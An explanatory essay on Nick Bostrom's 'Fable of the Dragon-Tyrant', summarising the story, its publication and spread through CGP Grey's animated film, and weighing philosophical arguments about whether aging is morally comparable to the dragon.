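# Bostrom's Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant: The Case Against Accepting Death by Aging

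## The story, its stated moral and how it spread

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* is a short story that makes a moral argument about aging and death. Nick Bostrom (2005), a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford University, published the five-page story in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In it, a kingdom feeds thousands of its people to a dragon every day. It has done so for centuries, and hardly anyone there still thinks the practice could end. The dragon stands for aging, which biologists also call senescence, the gradual bodily decline that makes illness and death more likely with each year of adult life. Bostrom wants readers to feel about aging as they do about the dragon, and then to act on that feeling.

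### The plot

At the start of the story the dragon demands ten thousand men and women every evening. It eats some on arrival and locks others in its mountain, where they waste away for months or years before it eats them. Priests curse it, warriors burn before they get close enough to strike, and chemists trick it into swallowing poison, which seems only to increase its appetite. People then give up and meet its demand. They send the old, who in this world are as healthy as the young, reasoning that the old have at least had a few decades of life. A bribe can briefly delay a person's turn, but by law nobody, including the king, can put it off forever. Spiritual men promise an afterlife without dragons, and others argue that the dragon has its place in nature or that it usefully keeps the population down. Most people try not to think about it.

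The dragon grows, and its demand rises to eighty thousand people a day. The king is now occupied with logistics. He builds a railway to the mountain, and every twenty minutes a train arrives full and goes back empty. A large administration grows up around the tribute, with registrars who track whose turn it is, collectors who fetch people in fast carts, clerks who pay pensions to the families, and comforters who ride along with drink and drugs. Scholars called dragonologists study how to make the process more efficient. Some also collect the dragon's shed scales and droppings, and the more they learn, the more invincible it looks, since they know of no material that will scratch the scales. All this takes up one seventh of the economy, and the cost is growing faster than the dragon.

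Meanwhile, technology is advancing faster. A reclusive sage predicts that people will one day build a device that can kill the dragon, but the king's scholars dismiss him. After the sage is fed to the dragon, one of them writes an obituary thanking the dragon for inspiring an interesting genre of literature. A few decades later, people can fly, and a dissenting dragonologist shows that a composite material can pierce a dragon scale. Engineers calculate that a large enough projectile made of it would go through the dragon's armor. It would be expensive, so they petition the king for money.

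The petition arrives while the king is at war with a tiger that has killed one farmer. He kills all 163 tigers in the jungle, and the petition is lost in the commotion. The scientists write again and learn that they must wait for the annual dragon budget. It is the largest so far and includes a second railway track, because the tribute has reached one hundred thousand people a day. Then rattlesnakes infest a distant village, the king leaves to deal with them, and the appeal is put in a cabinet in the castle basement. The scientists then tour the country giving lectures, which draw such large crowds that the king worries about his popularity. He calls a public hearing, although his advisors consider the scientists troublemakers and point out how many jobs depend on the dragon.

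At the hearing, the lead scientist tells the king that the missile will take fifteen to twenty years to build, or perhaps twelve with more money, and that she cannot guarantee it will work. The king's chief advisor for morality opposes her in the name of human dignity. Then a small boy shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his grandmother back, and the audience sides with him. The king gives in. The next morning, a billion people realize that their turn to be sent to the dragon will come before the missile is ready, and a cause that only a few visionaries had supported becomes everyone's top priority.

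The king promises success within the decade and sells his summer castle to help pay for the project. Test missiles drop to the ground or fly off in the wrong direction. One lands on a hospital and kills several hundred patients and staff, and the tests continue while people are still digging out the bodies. The dragon is still alive when the decade ends. In the twelfth year the team is ready a week before the launch date, but the king fears a failure that would delay them another four years, so he sends the lead scientist back to check everything again.

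On New Year's Eve, less than an hour before the launch, a young man who works as a junior clerk in the ministry of transportation jumps the fence. He has discovered that his father is on the last train, due at the mountain with a thousand other passengers five minutes before the missile launches. The king has kept the trains running to avoid disturbing the dragon. The clerk begs him to stop this one, but the king refuses, and guards carry the clerk away, still shouting.

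The missile hits, and the dragon falls. While the crowd cheers and the courtiers embrace, the king asks in a broken voice why they started so late, when they might have done this five or ten years earlier and saved millions. He kneels in the mud and asks the clerk to forgive him. The clerk, who turns out to be the boy from the hearing, answers that nobody could have saved his father without endangering the launch. He thanks the king for saving his life and the lives of his mother and sister. The king then tells his court that they will have "some reorganization to do" in the coming days.

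### Bostrom's own reading of it

Bostrom follows the fable with an essay-length moral. He thinks older stories about aging, which recommended resignation and putting one's affairs in order, gave sensible advice when nobody could do anything about aging. Scientists can now name lines of research that might lead to ways of slowing it, so he argues that stories counseling acceptance have become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". He calls such stories "deathist", a critical label that the people it describes rarely use for themselves. He infers from the likeness between the dragon and aging that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of senescence.

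Bostrom argues for a longer healthspan, the part of a person's life spent in good health, and he calls extra years of sickness at the end of life pointless. He expects lifespan and healthspan to increase together, because people whose aging had slowed or stopped would be healthy at ages when they would otherwise be dead.

Bostrom explains what some of the figures stand for. The dragon is aging, and the cost of the dragon administration is the cost of healthcare. The morality advisor represents the bioethicists of Bostrom's day, and Bostrom took the advisor's phrases mostly word for word from their writings. A note cites a 2003 essay by Leon Kass, an American critic of life extension. Bostrom leaves the other figures for the reader to interpret, though the meaning is probably clear for the people in white clothes who come to fetch the grandmother and for the comforters and their drugs.

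Bostrom also thinks the real world stood somewhere between the sage's prediction and the experiment with the pierced scale. His evidence is thin. In a straw poll at a gerontology congress, most participants thought it either probable or "not improbable" that thorough rejuvenation of middle-aged mice would become possible within ten to twenty years. "Not improbable" is a weak claim, and the poll asked about mice, not people. He also mentions calorie restriction, a diet low in calories but high in nutrients, which had lengthened life in every species researchers had tried it on, though he doubts that many people would accept lifelong hunger. He acknowledges that scientists agreed on neither the timescale nor the means, and that they had reached no consensus on whether the goal is achievable even in principle.

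After the general moral come eight lessons:

1. People grew so used to a recurring tragedy that many could no longer see it as bad. Aging has become a "fact of life" in the same way.
2. They took centuries of failure as proof that nobody could ever kill the dragon, and overlooked the quickening pace of technology. Bostrom asks whether we underrate the chances of a cure for aging for the same reason.
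3. Managing the damage crowded out any thought of its cause. One seventh was also the share of its economy that the United States spent on healthcare, and Bostrom complains that research money goes to individual diseases and not to aging itself.
4. The king's advisors treated the good of society as something apart from the good of the people in it.
5. The king had no sense of proportion. The tiger and the rattlesnakes were real threats, but small ones.
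6. Fine phrases about dignity obscured what the boy could see, that the dragon destroys people.
7. Until very late nobody felt the urgency. Bostrom puts the toll of aging at about seventy lives a minute, so that a cure one year later would cost more lives than Canada has people.
8. A world without the dragon will have troubles of its own, such as overpopulation and the need to find meaning in much longer lives. Bostrom is content to let the people of the fable work on those.

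Bostrom estimates that aging kills seventy people a minute, or 100,800 a day, which roughly matches the dragon's final daily tribute of one hundred thousand.

### Publication

According to its own record, the journal accepted the article on 29 April 2004 and first published it exactly a year later. It appeared in the May 2005 issue. The abstract in Oxford University's repository mentions the dragon, the king and an assembly of dragonologists, but not aging. By then the story was already online. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, carried the text as Bostrom (2004), *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, with a date of 9 November. A header on Bostrom's web page gives earlier dates, 2001 and 2002, but the notes below it cite works from 2003 and 2004, so the journal's record is the safer guide.

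In 2012 the magazine *Philosophy Now* printed a shorter version of Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*. In this version, the tribute rises directly from ten thousand to a hundred thousand, the trains run every ten minutes, and the dragonologists are called "dracologists". It omits the missile that hits the hospital and the note naming Kass. Bostrom describes the search for a cure as an "urgent, screaming moral imperative" in the longer text, but only as urgent in the shorter one. His website also links to translations into nineteen languages.

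### From advocates to a mass audience

The fable's natural audience was the life extension movement, which aims to lengthen human life by slowing, halting or reversing aging. People could still die from accidents and infections. Many of the movement's members are transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including aging. Bostrom had contacts in the movement from the start. He thanks Aubrey de Grey, among others, for comments on drafts. De Grey is a leading campaigner for rejuvenation research and the source of the straw poll on mice.

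A ten-minute animation of the fable appeared in April 2013. Danaylov (2013), in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, presented it to readers of his Singularity Weblog, and the lines he quotes from the morality advisor are closer to the *Philosophy Now* wording than to the journal's. The life-extension blog Fight Aging! also welcomed it. According to its post *An Animated Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, supporters had discussed animating the story a couple of years earlier and generally agreed that it was a good idea. The blogger already called the fable a "noted modern morality tale", though the praise came from someone who regarded the public's lack of interest in treating aging as everyday madness.

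The fable reached a much larger audience when CGP Grey, an American-Irish maker of educational videos, released a thirteen-minute film of it on 24 April 2018. Laughing Squid's *A Thought Provoking Fable About the Consequences of Delaying Creative Solutions* credits Knut J. Håland with the drawings and P DeVos with the animation. Grey explained the film's origins a few days later in *A Noble Profession* (Grey and Hurley, 2018), an episode of Cortex, the podcast he hosts with Myke Hurley. He had been half looking for a short story to adapt for about two years. He and a friend at Kurzgesagt, another educational channel, had planned a joint series about death, with three videos each, and the fable was to close it. Writing scripts usually slows Grey down, but this one was already written, so he expected the job to take three or four weeks.

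Grey's film of the fable took about half a year to make. The full text took thirty or thirty-five minutes to read aloud, and for long stretches he had nothing to show on screen. He kept going partly because he thinks the subject is important, and partly because he was disappointed with "Why Die?", his opening video for the series, and wanted another try. He considered the film among the worst returns on investment of any project he had worked on. He asked Bostrom for permission before he started and sent him the finished film, and Bostrom thanked him for it.

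Grey found the rattlesnakes hardest to cut because he loved them as a picture of the difference between the urgent and the important. He removed them last, after test viewers told him that nobody cared about snakes in a story about a dragon. He also made one substantial addition by giving the king, who has no wife in Bostrom's version, a queen. She sits behind him at the hearing and celebrates the successful test launch with him, but by the time the clerk begs for his father's life, she is gone and the king has only a locket. Hurley, who did not know the original, thought that this greatly improved the scene because it shows that the king has already given up the person closest to him and is asking the clerk to bear only what he has borne himself. The loss also makes him easier to forgive than Bostrom's king, who is at fault for years of neglect and has no private grief to soften that.

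Grey was pleased with the film, but he told listeners to read the paper, which he called "indisputably more convincing and more interesting" than his version. The film cut well over half of the reading time, but The Next Web's *To hell with aging* (2018) described it as a complete narration of the original story.

When Grey and Hurley recorded their episode, a couple of days after the release, the film was approaching a million views and had 14,000 comments. Hurley compared this with one of Grey's most popular videos, "The Rules for Rulers", which had 19,000 comments on six million views, so the fable was drawing more than four times as many comments per view. People clearly wanted to argue about it, but the comment counts don't show how many it persuaded. Grey remarked only that some viewers had very interesting interpretations.

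The Life Extension Advocacy Foundation's *CGP Grey: The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* gave the film "unanimous" praise. The foundation saw the film, "Why Die?" and two videos that Kurzgesagt had made with its help in 2017 as an early sign that the topic was leaving the fringe. Fight Aging!'s *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant, and the Courage to Speak Out* was more sober. The blogger thought the movement had grown so much since 2005 that many of its newer members might never have heard of the fable. The Methuselah Foundation, a charity that funds work on aging, shared the piece with its readers as *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*.

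The story has also spread among the rationalists, an online community around the forum LessWrong whose members are concerned with reasoning, bias and the future of technology. The editors of LessWrong's *Parables & Fables* page list Bostrom's story first among the external links, ahead of "The Emperor's New Clothes" and two pieces by the essayist Scott Alexander, and also link to Grey's film.

Sam Clarke (2021) posted the film on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, because so many people he met had not seen it. In the post, *CGP Grey*, he called it "probably the most moving piece of EA content" he knew of. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority of our time, has much of its following in effective altruism, and one reply listed other moving works that included *The Precipice*,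 a longtermist book by Toby Ord, who had commented on drafts of the fable. Another reader, new to the story, liked it as an introduction to choosing which problems deserve priority and convincing others of the choice, and did not mention aging. These few reactions do not show that the fable affected research funding or brought anyone into the field.

A writer at the blog kottke.org also overlooked aging at first, according to the post *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*. The writer watched Grey's film before reading Bostrom's moral and thought it might be about guns, climate change, agriculture, the Industrial Revolution or racism, but then found it was "more literal than that".

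## Whether aging is morally like the dragon

A viewer who takes the dragon for climate change or racism can still follow the story. Bostrom's argument, however, needs the dragon to stand for aging in particular. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people in the fable have obvious and compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon.
2. Our situation with aging is "ethically isomorphic" to their situation with the dragon.
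3. Therefore we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of aging.

The second premise, that the two situations are ethically isomorphic, is a strong claim. In mathematics, two structures are isomorphic if their parts pair off one to one and all the relations between the parts carry over. Bostrom's wording therefore allows the situations to differ in any respect that has no bearing on what people ought to do, so it is no objection that the dragon is a monster and aging is a biological process. But every morally relevant feature has to match, and a single mismatch makes the premise false as he words it. The conclusion could still be true, since people may have compelling reasons to end aging that differ from the king's reasons or weigh less, but readers would then have to work out how much of their verdict on the dragon applies to aging.

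### What the dragon's victims lose

Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise, but it matters why it is true, because the same reason has to hold for aging. The dragon causes fear and grief, but it mainly kills people, so the premise depends largely on death being bad for the person who dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), perhaps the most influential case against this comes from the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death has not happened to us while we are alive, and that afterwards there is nobody left for it to harm.

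Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) defends what philosophers now call the deprivation account, which holds that death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. Nagel thinks people object to losing life rather than to being dead. Few regret the ages before their birth, and most would not mind being frozen for years if they lost no conscious life. To show that a loss can be bad for someone who never feels it, he imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant. We pity the man, despite his contentment, because of the person he was and could still have been.

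The Roman poet Lucretius asked why anyone should fear the time after death when nobody minds the time before birth. Nagel answers that a person who died later would have had more life, whereas anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. In a footnote, however, he considers an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people grow from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner. They would have lost a great deal of life by being born late, but their regret would differ from what many people feel about death, so Nagel suspects that the deprivation account leaves something out.

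For aging, the harder question is whether people can lose something that no member of their species has ever had. Nagel leans toward thinking they can. He recognizes that most people find Keats's death in his twenties tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82, and he considers whether death at the end of a normal lifespan is no misfortune for a human being, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. But if we were all going to die after six months of agony, he argues, inevitability would not make the agony any less unpleasant. He suggests that death at 80 may likewise be "a more widespread tragedy".

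The fable makes the same point. Everyone in the kingdom has expected for centuries to be eaten by the dragon, yet no reader concludes that this makes it all right. But the kingdom's elders would go on living if the dragon left them alone, whereas aging people would need a different biology. Nagel accepts that a possibility can be so remote that missing it is not a misfortune, and nobody has yet lived 150 healthy years. This difference between aging and the dragon matters less as a treatment gets closer.

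In *Death and the Value of Life*, Jeff McMahan (1988) raised a difficulty about deaths that something else would have caused anyway. A woman of 90 who dies of pneumonia might otherwise have died of heart failure within the year, in which case the pneumonia deprived her of little, though she lost a great deal compared with the life she would have had without aging. The deprivation account therefore supports Bostrom's attack on aging as a whole more than it would support an attack on any one disease of old age. In *Tragedy and delight*, David Gems (2011), a biologist of aging at University College London, compares treating single diseases to Heracles' fight with the Hydra, which grew two new heads for each one he cut off. A patient survives a heart attack with the help of drugs, then dies of cancer and dementia.

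### Healthy elders and slow decline

The dragon's victims are old but healthy, whereas aging wears people down over decades, and many are frail and ill by the time they die. The closest parallel in the story is the prisoners who wither away inside the mountain, but they decline only after the dragon has them.

Aging is in one way worse than the dragon, because it takes people's health before it kills them, while the dragon leaves them their health until the day they are taken to it. This decline also makes death in old age easier to accept, since the person has often already lost much of what death would take. Bostrom can answer that aging took those things too. That seems right, but it shifts the argument from death to the loss of health. The story horrifies readers by sending healthy people to their deaths, but in the moral Bostrom asks readers to support a longer healthspan and says that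 a longer lifespan is not the point in itself.

A longtime subscriber to the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, writing for general practitioners in 2007, complained that the claim about healthspan was obvious and "scarcely needed the dragon", and recalled giving up on the journal soon after reading the fable.

The claim is apparently less obvious to the public. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, cite a survey in which 60 percent of respondents chose the shortest lifespan on offer, 80 years. When Donner and colleagues stipulated good health, they found support for longer lives rose by an order of magnitude. Many people who hear "longer life" probably picture a longer old age. The complaint still has some merit, because a plain statement about health was enough to change people's answers without the fable.

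It is less clear that medicine can achieve what the fable recommends. Gems distinguishes three aims. "Compressed morbidity" would prevent the illnesses of old age without changing the aging process, so people would live about as long as they do now but spend less time ill. "Arrested aging" would stop or reverse the process, and "decelerated aging" would slow it. Gems considers compressed morbidity somewhat unrealistic, because aging and its diseases are hard to separate, and arrested aging very remote. Researchers have already slowed aging in laboratory animals. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, also doubts that medicine can compress morbidity without extending life. Healthy people are less likely to die than sick people, so a treatment that makes people healthier in old age will usually help them live longer too.

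Killing the dragon means that nobody will wither in the mountain again, but slowing aging would probably not spare people the illness at the end of life. In *The aging-disease false dichotomy*, Gems does dismiss the fear of a fate like that of Tithonus, who in Greek myth lived forever but kept growing older. He knows of no researcher who has ever produced a worm or a fruit fly like that. Animal studies suggest that people would more likely live longer and spend the same number of years in ill health at the end. A person who now lives 80 years and is ill for ten of them spends an eighth of life ill. If that person lived 110 years with the same ten years of illness, the share would fall to an eleventh. Gems allows that the number of years in ill health might also rise.

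The dragon also differs from aging in that the kingdom's own officials deliver its victims. Readers are outraged partly by this and by the hate in the dragon's eyes. Nobody hands anyone over to aging. Neglecting to look for a cure may be a grave failing, but it is a failure to rescue, which many moral views treat as less serious than helping a killer. Bostrom rests his case on the lives lost, which are lost either way, so this difference undermines the anger readers carry over from the story more than it undermines his reasons.

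### One missile or fewer trains

The missile ends the tribute at once. In a letter to the journal, *Slaying the dragon of the ages*, the bioethicist Søren Holm (2004) agreed with much of the fable's philosophy but doubted that medicine could do the same. He argued that treatments that extend life would only reduce the number of trains going up the mountain. To stop the trains, people would need to become immortal, which for a body means being indestructible. He asked whether current research was likely to produce the missile or just "an anorexic tablet for dragons", a pill to curb the dragon's appetite.

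The arithmetic supports him. In a population of constant size, the number of deaths a year equals the population divided by the average lifespan. With eight billion people and an average lifespan of 80 years, 100 million people would die each year, or about 274,000 a day. If the average lifespan were 112 years, about 196,000 would die each day, and if it were 1,000 years, about 22,000.

But Holm asks for too much if the dragon represents aging rather than death in general. The fable has other killers, including a tiger and a stray missile, and the king's subjects will presumably go on dying in such ways. Susan Levin (2024), in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, makes the same distinction, noting that people who did not age could still have fatal accidents. She still uses "ageless" and "immortal" interchangeably because aging is the route to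 death that preoccupies people most. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a more exact term, "medical immortality", for the condition of people who cannot die of disease or age but could still be murdered.

Killing the dragon would require a complete end to aging, but not indestructible bodies, and Holm's question about ending aging is still a good one. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* lists methods that have lengthened the lives of animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Other methods clear out senescent cells, which have stopped working and give off inflammatory signals, or reset old cells with the technique that makes cloning possible. Even doubling the human lifespan would count as a tablet on Holm's terms.

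Two weeks before Holm's letter, Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, had suggested how a tablet might lead to the rocket. He was commenting on a radio debate between Leon Kass and the biologist David Sinclair. Sinclair had said that medicine could extend human life only modestly, by perhaps 30 percent. Kass replied that modest success in science tends to spur people on and often leads to advances far beyond what they expected. De Grey agrees with Kass about this but hopes for the outcome that Kass fears. Kass's claim is a prediction about research, and the evidence from the worm does not yet support it.

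A tablet would still be worth having. The philosopher John Harris, who like Julian Savulescu commented on drafts of the fable, holds that saving a life and delaying a death are equivalent. He infers that anyone with a duty to save lives has an equal duty to extend them indefinitely (Savulescu 2025, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*). Gems makes a similar argument about smallpox. Its eradication in 1977 must have increased the number of people with Alzheimer's, since more people reached the age at which it is common, but nobody thinks worse of the eradication for that. Everyone dies of something, so medicine only ever postpones illness, and slowing aging would postpone Alzheimer's in the same way.

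Gems admits that he still has a doubt, because smallpox killing a child seems worse than Alzheimer's killing an old woman. He replies that only the young imagine that old people are ready to put up with the diseases of age. That may be true, but on the deprivation account the child still loses far more life, however the old woman feels about her own death. Sending fewer trains to the dragon is a gain, but the size of the gain depends on how many good years each spared passenger gets, which a count of lives saved does not measure.

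The lack of an end point is a harder problem for the analogy. Smallpox research had a goal and reached it, as the king's project did. Gems considers a projection by the biologist Richard Miller in which people live to 112 on average and to 140 at most. About as many people would still die of the diseases of aging, only later. Researchers' duty to relieve their suffering would be as pressing as before, and would remain so after the next extension. Gems finds this "rather unsettling", though not a reason to stop.

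### The costs of success

In the fable, the king's victory takes a lot of money, and there is an accident at a hospital and one last train of victims along the way. The lasting problems would come after the story ends, and population growth is the most obvious of them. Couples in the kingdom often have a dozen children because of the dragon. After the launch, a hundred thousand fewer people die each day, which adds 36.5 million people a year unless families get smaller. Bostrom suggests in his eighth lesson that people might have fewer children and have them later, use more efficient technology or eventually colonize space, but he doesn't develop these suggestions.

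He defends this attitude in *Recent Developments*. He writes that we should ask whether any problem longer lives might cause is bad enough to justify sacrificing up to 100,000 lives a day to avoid having to solve it. The test works well for crowding. Nobody proposes to make room by killing the old, and Harris suggests that limiting births may be preferable to limiting lifespans. However, the figure assumes a complete cure. If a treatment adds thirty years, the same people die thirty years later, so we should weigh the problem against those thirty years. The test also assumes that people could solve the problem after lives were extended, but longer lives might make some problems harder to solve.

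Slower generational turnover might be such a problem. A stable population has as many births as deaths, so if its members lived 1,000 years instead of 80, it would have room for less than a tenth as many newcomers each year. In Cato Unbound's *Eros and Thanatos* (2007), Diana Schaub, a member of the US President's Council on Bioethics, raised the prospect of living "under the reign of the self-preoccupied baby-boomers forever". Transhumanists can share this worry. Levin quotes one, Steve Fuller, who thinks that breaks in the history of thought have often required new generations "unburdened with the experience of their elders".

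Bostrom answers fears of rule by the old by citing Robert Binstock, who found that older Americans do not vote as a bloc. This is some evidence that pensioners will not vote themselves ever larger benefits. But it comes from people with ordinary lifespans, and we can infer little from it about professors, judges or dictators who never have to retire. Levin considers all claims about the effects on society speculative, including the hopeful ones. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought a finite life was better for the individual too, but he saw that this needed a separate argument, because overpopulation would not show that ending aging was bad for the person who stopped aging.

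Savulescu, Brian Earp and colleagues asked 198 members of the British public to weigh long lives against new ones. In this unpublished research, people chose between pairs of possible future worlds:

| Fewer people with longer lives | More people with shorter lives |
|---|---|
| 2 million living 100 years: 69% | 64 million living 75 years: 31% |
| 2 million living 200 years: 52% | 64 million living 100 years: 48% |
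| 2 million living 200 years: 36% | 8 million living 150 years: 64% |

In the first choice, more than two thirds of respondents preferred a world where each person lives to 100 over one with 24 times as many total years of life. Savulescu reports that the preference began to flip at 150 years, and in the last choice most people preferred the shorter lives even though the difference in numbers was much smaller. With 198 respondents, random error alone is about seven percentage points either way, so the 52 percent is indistinguishable from an even split, while the other two majorities are clear. A sample of this size from one country can't represent humanity, and Savulescu himself treats public preferences as something to weigh together with moral theories.

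The survey's respondents also faced a different question from the king's. They chose which people should exist in the future, and nobody already alive had to die to make room for them. Someone could prefer the world in which 8 million people live to 150 and still want a doctor to save her mother at 151.

Gems presents the choice as a dilemma. Slowing aging would greatly reduce illness at any given age, an achievement he thinks perhaps only antibiotics could match, but it would also lengthen life, possibly to 150 years or more. People can pursue it and risk lifespans that are "socially and existentially problematic", or they can refuse and allow preventable suffering on a great scale. They could not have the health benefits without the longer life, just as they could not separate the effects of an Alzheimer's cure that also raised intelligence far above normal. Gems chooses to pursue it because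 relief from disease carries far greater moral weight, and he describes the extra years as a side effect that people may simply have to accept. The king in Bostrom's fable never faces this dilemma, since nothing about life without the dragon gives his subjects a serious reason to hesitate. Gems still comes close to Bostrom's conclusion, but his argument acknowledges the drawbacks and does not require aging to match the dragon in every respect.

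## Whether accepting death is a bias

Many people are content to leave aging alone, which is odd if the reasons for slowing it are as strong as Gems and Bostrom think. Bostrom thinks people have grown used to aging, as the king's subjects grew used to the dragon. Calling someone a "deathist" depends on this explanation, because it treats their acceptance of death as a symptom of habituation rather than a view they might hold for good reasons.

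### Resignation, adaptation and bias

The fable treats several similar-looking attitudes as one. A woman of 85 may think her death will be a great loss and still accept it because she cannot prevent it. She is not mistaken about anything, and she would probably take a cure if a doctor offered her one.

With an adaptive preference, people go further and stop wanting what they think they cannot have, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The kingdom's orators go this far when they teach that ending up in the dragon's stomach is part of the meaning of being human. In *Recent Developments*, Bostrom relays a comparison with Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages become attached to their captors and have even raised money for their legal defense. He suggests that accepting aging may likewise help people cope, until it leads them to obstruct their own rescue.

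Status-quo bias can occur even when the alternative is readily available. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2 percent chose to keep their service, and only 5.7 percent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. Among the customers with less reliable power, 58.3 percent also chose their own service, and only 5.8 percent wanted the better one. Some customers may have had good reasons, because they had arranged their lives around the supply they were used to. Bostrom and Ord admit that irrationality is hard to prove, and they rely on the combined evidence of many such studies.

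When a remedy appears, resignation should end at once and an adaptive preference should fade more slowly, while status-quo bias could persist even after the cure is available. In the fable, killing the dragon becomes everyone's first concern the morning after the hearing. Most of the king's subjects, then, had been resigned or had adapted, and few can have been biased in Bostrom and Ord's sense.

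The prospect of a remedy is also why Bostrom objects to deathist stories. These comforting falsehoods did little harm when rejecting them could not have saved anyone. They became harmful once research could bring a treatment closer, because people who think aging is acceptable will not push for that research. The treatment then arrives later, and some of those who die in the meantime could have lived.

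The claim depends on whether acceptance holds research back. Richard Faragher, a biologist at the University of Brighton, thinks it does. In *Should we treat aging as a disease?* he imagines a country called Nofruit, where everyone has scurvy. People there consider scurvy natural because it is universal, so hardly any scientists look for a cure, although orange juice would cure it.

But Bostrom also reports more mundane obstacles to aging research, which he takes from Richard Miller. Senators and voters lost their parents to particular diseases, and there are lobbies for research on those diseases. Experiments on aging in mammals usually take more than four years, which is too long for young scientists who need publications. There was also no good way to test a treatment except to wait for the animals to die. These obstacles would remain even if nobody thought death was good. Miller also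 complains of public prejudice, but the people he describes fear a world full of sick old people. Their fear comes from a mistake about what the research would achieve and has little to do with accepting death.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If they also think that lowering it would not be better, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, and should explain why. If they have no good explanation, we have reason to suspect bias. This is because a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, where a small step in either direction makes things worse, and it would be a coincidence if the present level happened to be one of them.

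Bostrom and Ord's example is intelligence, but LessWrong's *reversal test* applies the idea to lifespan. Almost nobody thinks 40 healthy years would be better than 80, so someone who thinks 160 would be too many has to explain why 80 is best. According to Bostrom, the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 150 years, or more than 37 years in total. Someone who defended the normal length of life at the start of that period would have been defending a much shorter one. A critic can reply that the longest human lives have stayed at about 120 years, so medicine has only helped more people live out their natural span. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the natural span is a good one.

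With steps this large, however, the test is weaker than it seems. Someone can think that 160 and 40 years are both worse than 80 without believing that 80 is best, because the best length might be 100. To find a bias toward 80, we have to ask about smaller steps, such as 85 and 75. Anyone who would welcome five more healthy years is no longer defending the status quo. They still have to say where to stop, but finding that difficult is not a sign of bias. People may also prefer 80 for reasons other than its being the status quo. Many of the Americans who chose 80 years in a survey were probably trying to avoid frailty, since people's answers changed when they were promised good health.

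The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. He argues that they need to modify it and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that defenders of the status quo can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of answer. One is that evolution has sometimes already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. This answer fails for aging. Few of our distant ancestors lived long enough to benefit from stronger defenses against it, whereas tortoises, whose shells protect them from accidents, can live for more than 150 years. Evolution also favors traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make life better.

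Transition costs are a stronger answer. The United States keeps its units of measurement although few people doubt that the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, and someone could oppose them for that reason without thinking that 80 years is the ideal lifespan. Bostrom and Ord reply that such disruption happens once, while the benefits are permanent. But some drawbacks of longer lives, such as slower generational turnover, would be permanent too.

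One can also appeal to risk if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since things may turn out better or worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as literature or music. To use this answer against longer lives, a critic has to name a loss that would outweigh the extra years, perhaps the harm done by a dictator who never grows old.

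### The advisor's speech and Kass's case

The king's morality advisor does give reasons for keeping the dragon. Bostrom says the advisor's phrases are mostly verbatim and cites Kass's *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003) for them. At least one of the speech's main sentences does come from Kass. The advisor calls human finitude "a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not", and Levin quotes the same sentence from Kass's 2001 essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, except that Kass wrote "every human individual". One sentence does not prove that the phrases are mostly verbatim, and the lines that mention the dragon must at least have been adapted. The closing claim that being eaten fulfills human nature is satire.

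The speech misleads more by what it omits. Kass opens the 2003 essay with a toast to biomedical science and says that we should be deeply grateful for its cures and for the lives it has prolonged, but the advisor expresses no such gratitude. In an interview for the website SAGE Crossroads, Kass included the wish for a longer and more vigorous life among desires that are for the most part "perfectly reasonable". In the essay, Kass also sets aside the easier objections, that such technologies may be unsafe, unfairly distributed or forced on people, and asks whether an ageless body would be good to have even if everyone could have one safely and by choice.

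He thinks it would not be, because people live well partly by knowing that their time is short. "To number our days is the condition for making them count," he writes in a line Levin quotes. He expects boredom without aging and death. He also thinks people long for a completeness that no amount of extra time would supply. He believes that devotion to the next generation conflicts with the wish to stay young, which he calls "childish and narcissistic" in a passage Bostrom reproduces.

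These beliefs may well comfort someone who has to die, but they could still be true, just as a patient who hopes that a lump is harmless is often right. A psychological explanation can remove one kind of support for them. If people would come to accept death whether or not it was good for them, its wide acceptance is no evidence that it is good. Kass's arguments don't rely on that acceptance, so they have to be answered separately. Critics can also offer the same kind of explanation for the transhumanists' views. Levin attributes their confidence to a yearning to escape limits that distress them, and Bostrom and Ord concede that their opponents could accuse them of a bias toward the new.

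The reversal test helps to find a gap in Kass's argument about numbered days. A person who will die at 160 also has numbered days. If a shortage of time makes people use it well, they should use 60 years better than 80, yet Kass is grateful for the medicine that has prolonged life. His worry about the next generation doesn't have this gap, because it grows as lives get longer and could justify limiting lifespan at some point, though not necessarily at 80.

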